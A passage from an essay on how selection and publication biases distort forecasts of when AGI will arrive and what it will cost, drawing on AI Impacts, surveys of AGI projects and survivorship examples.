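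Selection is one of three explanations that Grace considers. AGI researchers may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do, or they may know more about AGI than other researchers and be right that it is near. She tried to work out what pattern of dates each explanation would produce, but all three fitted the data about equally well. She finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the gap. AI Impacts suggests that the bias is probably no larger than the gap, which is roughly two decades.

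In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Working in AI did not seem to make people much better at predicting when AGI would arrive. Estimating its cost is probably no easier, since that also requires guessing what people still have to discover.

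The people who publish predictions may not even be typical of their own group. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, while the other five leave it out. The published predictions therefore average about 2025, although the average for all ten people is 2050. Cost estimates probably have the same bias, because someone who thinks AGI will cost $10 million has a plan to publish, while someone who thinks it will cost $1 trillion usually has nothing to propose.

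### Two counts of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first such survey and found 45 AGI projects. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. A recount with the new methods found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from better searching.

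Most of the 72 projects were small to medium-sized. Fitzgerald and colleagues classify a project as small if it has about five or fewer full-time staff, medium if it has about 15 to 30, and large if it has about 50 or more, though they also consider funding and publications. At the $130,000 a person in Goertzel's budget, five people would cost $650,000 a year. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two attempts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest.

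The worked example shows how little we can infer about cost from the number of projects. The table treats the 72 projects as 72 founders with $10 million each and gives the true cost of AGI that would produce that many founders.

| Researchers who considered starting a project | Tenfold errors | Hundredfold errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $290 million | $8 billion |
| 50,000 | $10 billion | $9 trillion |

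Nobody knows how many people considered starting a project and decided against it, or how wrong their cost estimates were, so the count of 72 teams could be consistent with almost any cost. Many of those teams may also have had no firm belief about cost. Fifteen were based at least partly in universities, where most researchers wanted to advance knowledge and may have been content to study intelligence without finishing an AGI.

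The counting rules were selective too. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey. Their count would therefore miss a company that was building increasingly general systems without calling them AGI.

The count also leaves out a point in favour of small projects. DeepMind and OpenAI began as small projects, but by 2020 they were among the four largest on the list. When a small project does well, investors or buyers usually give it more money, and it stops being small. A later observer sees successful large projects and struggling small ones, and cannot tell how far the successful ones would have got on their original budgets.

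### Projects and costs that stay out of sight

Some projects never appear in any survey. The 2017 survey missed 25 of the 70 or more projects that were active at the time. Six of those 25 could not have been found, because they had no public website until later. From this, Fitzgerald and colleagues estimate that about six more projects were active but not yet visible in 2020. The true number could be higher, since their method only detects hidden projects that eventually go public and misses teams that work in secret and then give up.

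Failures are hard to learn from even when the project was public. Thirteen of the 70 projects had become inactive by 2020. In some cases the leader had retired or left, and Microsoft had bought and dissolved one company. For most, the survey recorded only that activity seemed to have stopped, so an observer cannot tell whether the idea failed or the money ran out.

Counting only the projects that succeed understates what success costs. Suppose a hundred groups spend $10 million each and one of them builds AGI. Journalists would report that AGI cost $10 million, but the groups together spent $1 billion to produce one success, and a donor who backed one group at random would have had a 1 per cent chance of picking the right one. Similarly, the $1,000 that the Wright brothers spent on their aeroplane leaves out what other early experimenters spent, including the French enthusiasts who founded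 a society to promote heavier-than-air flight in 1863, forty years before the Wrights flew.

Costs are also easier to see at some projects than at others. DeepSeek's $5.6 million final training run became famous, but its full budget is still known only from outside estimates. The best-documented budgets belong to very large companies. Anthropic had to publish accounts to sell shares, and journalists had good reason to look for OpenAI's. Few people would look for the accounts of a company with five employees. Headlines may therefore lead people to underestimate what AI costs to develop, and people who rely on published accounts see hardly any cheap projects.

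Whether anyone would notice a small project just before it succeeded depends on how its system improved. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that the AI field would be well aware of important breakthroughs. He expects partly general systems to become useful products long before any system reaches human level, and thinks companies and armed forces would invest massively in an AI that was almost at human level. DeepMind fits this pattern, since Google bought it soon after its Atari program appeared.

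Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to look unimpressive beside language models until shortly before it overtakes them. Regulators might not notice it either, because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of California's threshold. A small group with nothing to sell might prefer to stay quiet, whereas companies with products are easier to watch, partly because they choose to be. Altman told the Stanford students that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world knew nothing, and that this was one reason to release imperfect products early.

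How reassuring it is to see no promising small project depends on which of them is right. Suppose someone starts by putting the chance that a small project is within a year of AGI at 1 per cent. Seeing no sign of one lowers that chance to 0.2 per cent if people would notice such a project 80 per cent of the time, but only to 0.8 per cent if they would notice it 20 per cent of the time.

### Evidence that is harder to bias

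One remedy is to choose respondents for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about AGI. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled the audience at a series of lectures in London. Most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, a far more cautious forecast than that of McCarthy's laboratory. Much later, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and checked whether some groups had been more willing to answer (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). People who expect a lot from AI may still be more likely to become AI researchers, but this method at least includes many who have never tried to build AGI.

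AI Impacts notes that calculations other people can check are also less vulnerable to this bias, because it enters through personal judgement. Critics of Cotra's forecast could find and correct the input she got wrong, but nobody could do that with Goertzel's sense of which problems a good team would solve.

Estimates made before the outcome are valuable because nobody can adjust them afterwards. For example, anyone can compare the forecasts for chips and robots in Sutskever's 2017 email with what happened. But a single correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgement if many people made forecasts. In the example with tenfold errors, about 35 of the thousand researchers would guess within 10 per cent of the true cost by luck. If AGI turns out to cost $10 billion, some of those 35 will seem to have had unusual foresight. To learn whether their judgement was good, we would have to look at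 their other forecasts, and at the forecasts of people who turned out to be wrong.

Audited accounts do not depend on what a developer believes about AGI, and the accountants who prepare them have no reason to take sides in this dispute. But accounts cannot show whether a company could have done the same work for less money.

The most persuasive statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Goertzel wanted donors to believe that a small team could succeed, yet he admitted that building an adult-level AGI quickly would cost far more than his toddler-level one. Brockman was helping to raise billions for OpenAI when he wrote in his private notes that more money would not yet speed it up. Amodei, whose company depends on investors paying for enormous training runs, revealed how little Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train. DeepSeek, which owed much of its fame to cheap training,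 admitted that too little computation had held V3.2 back.
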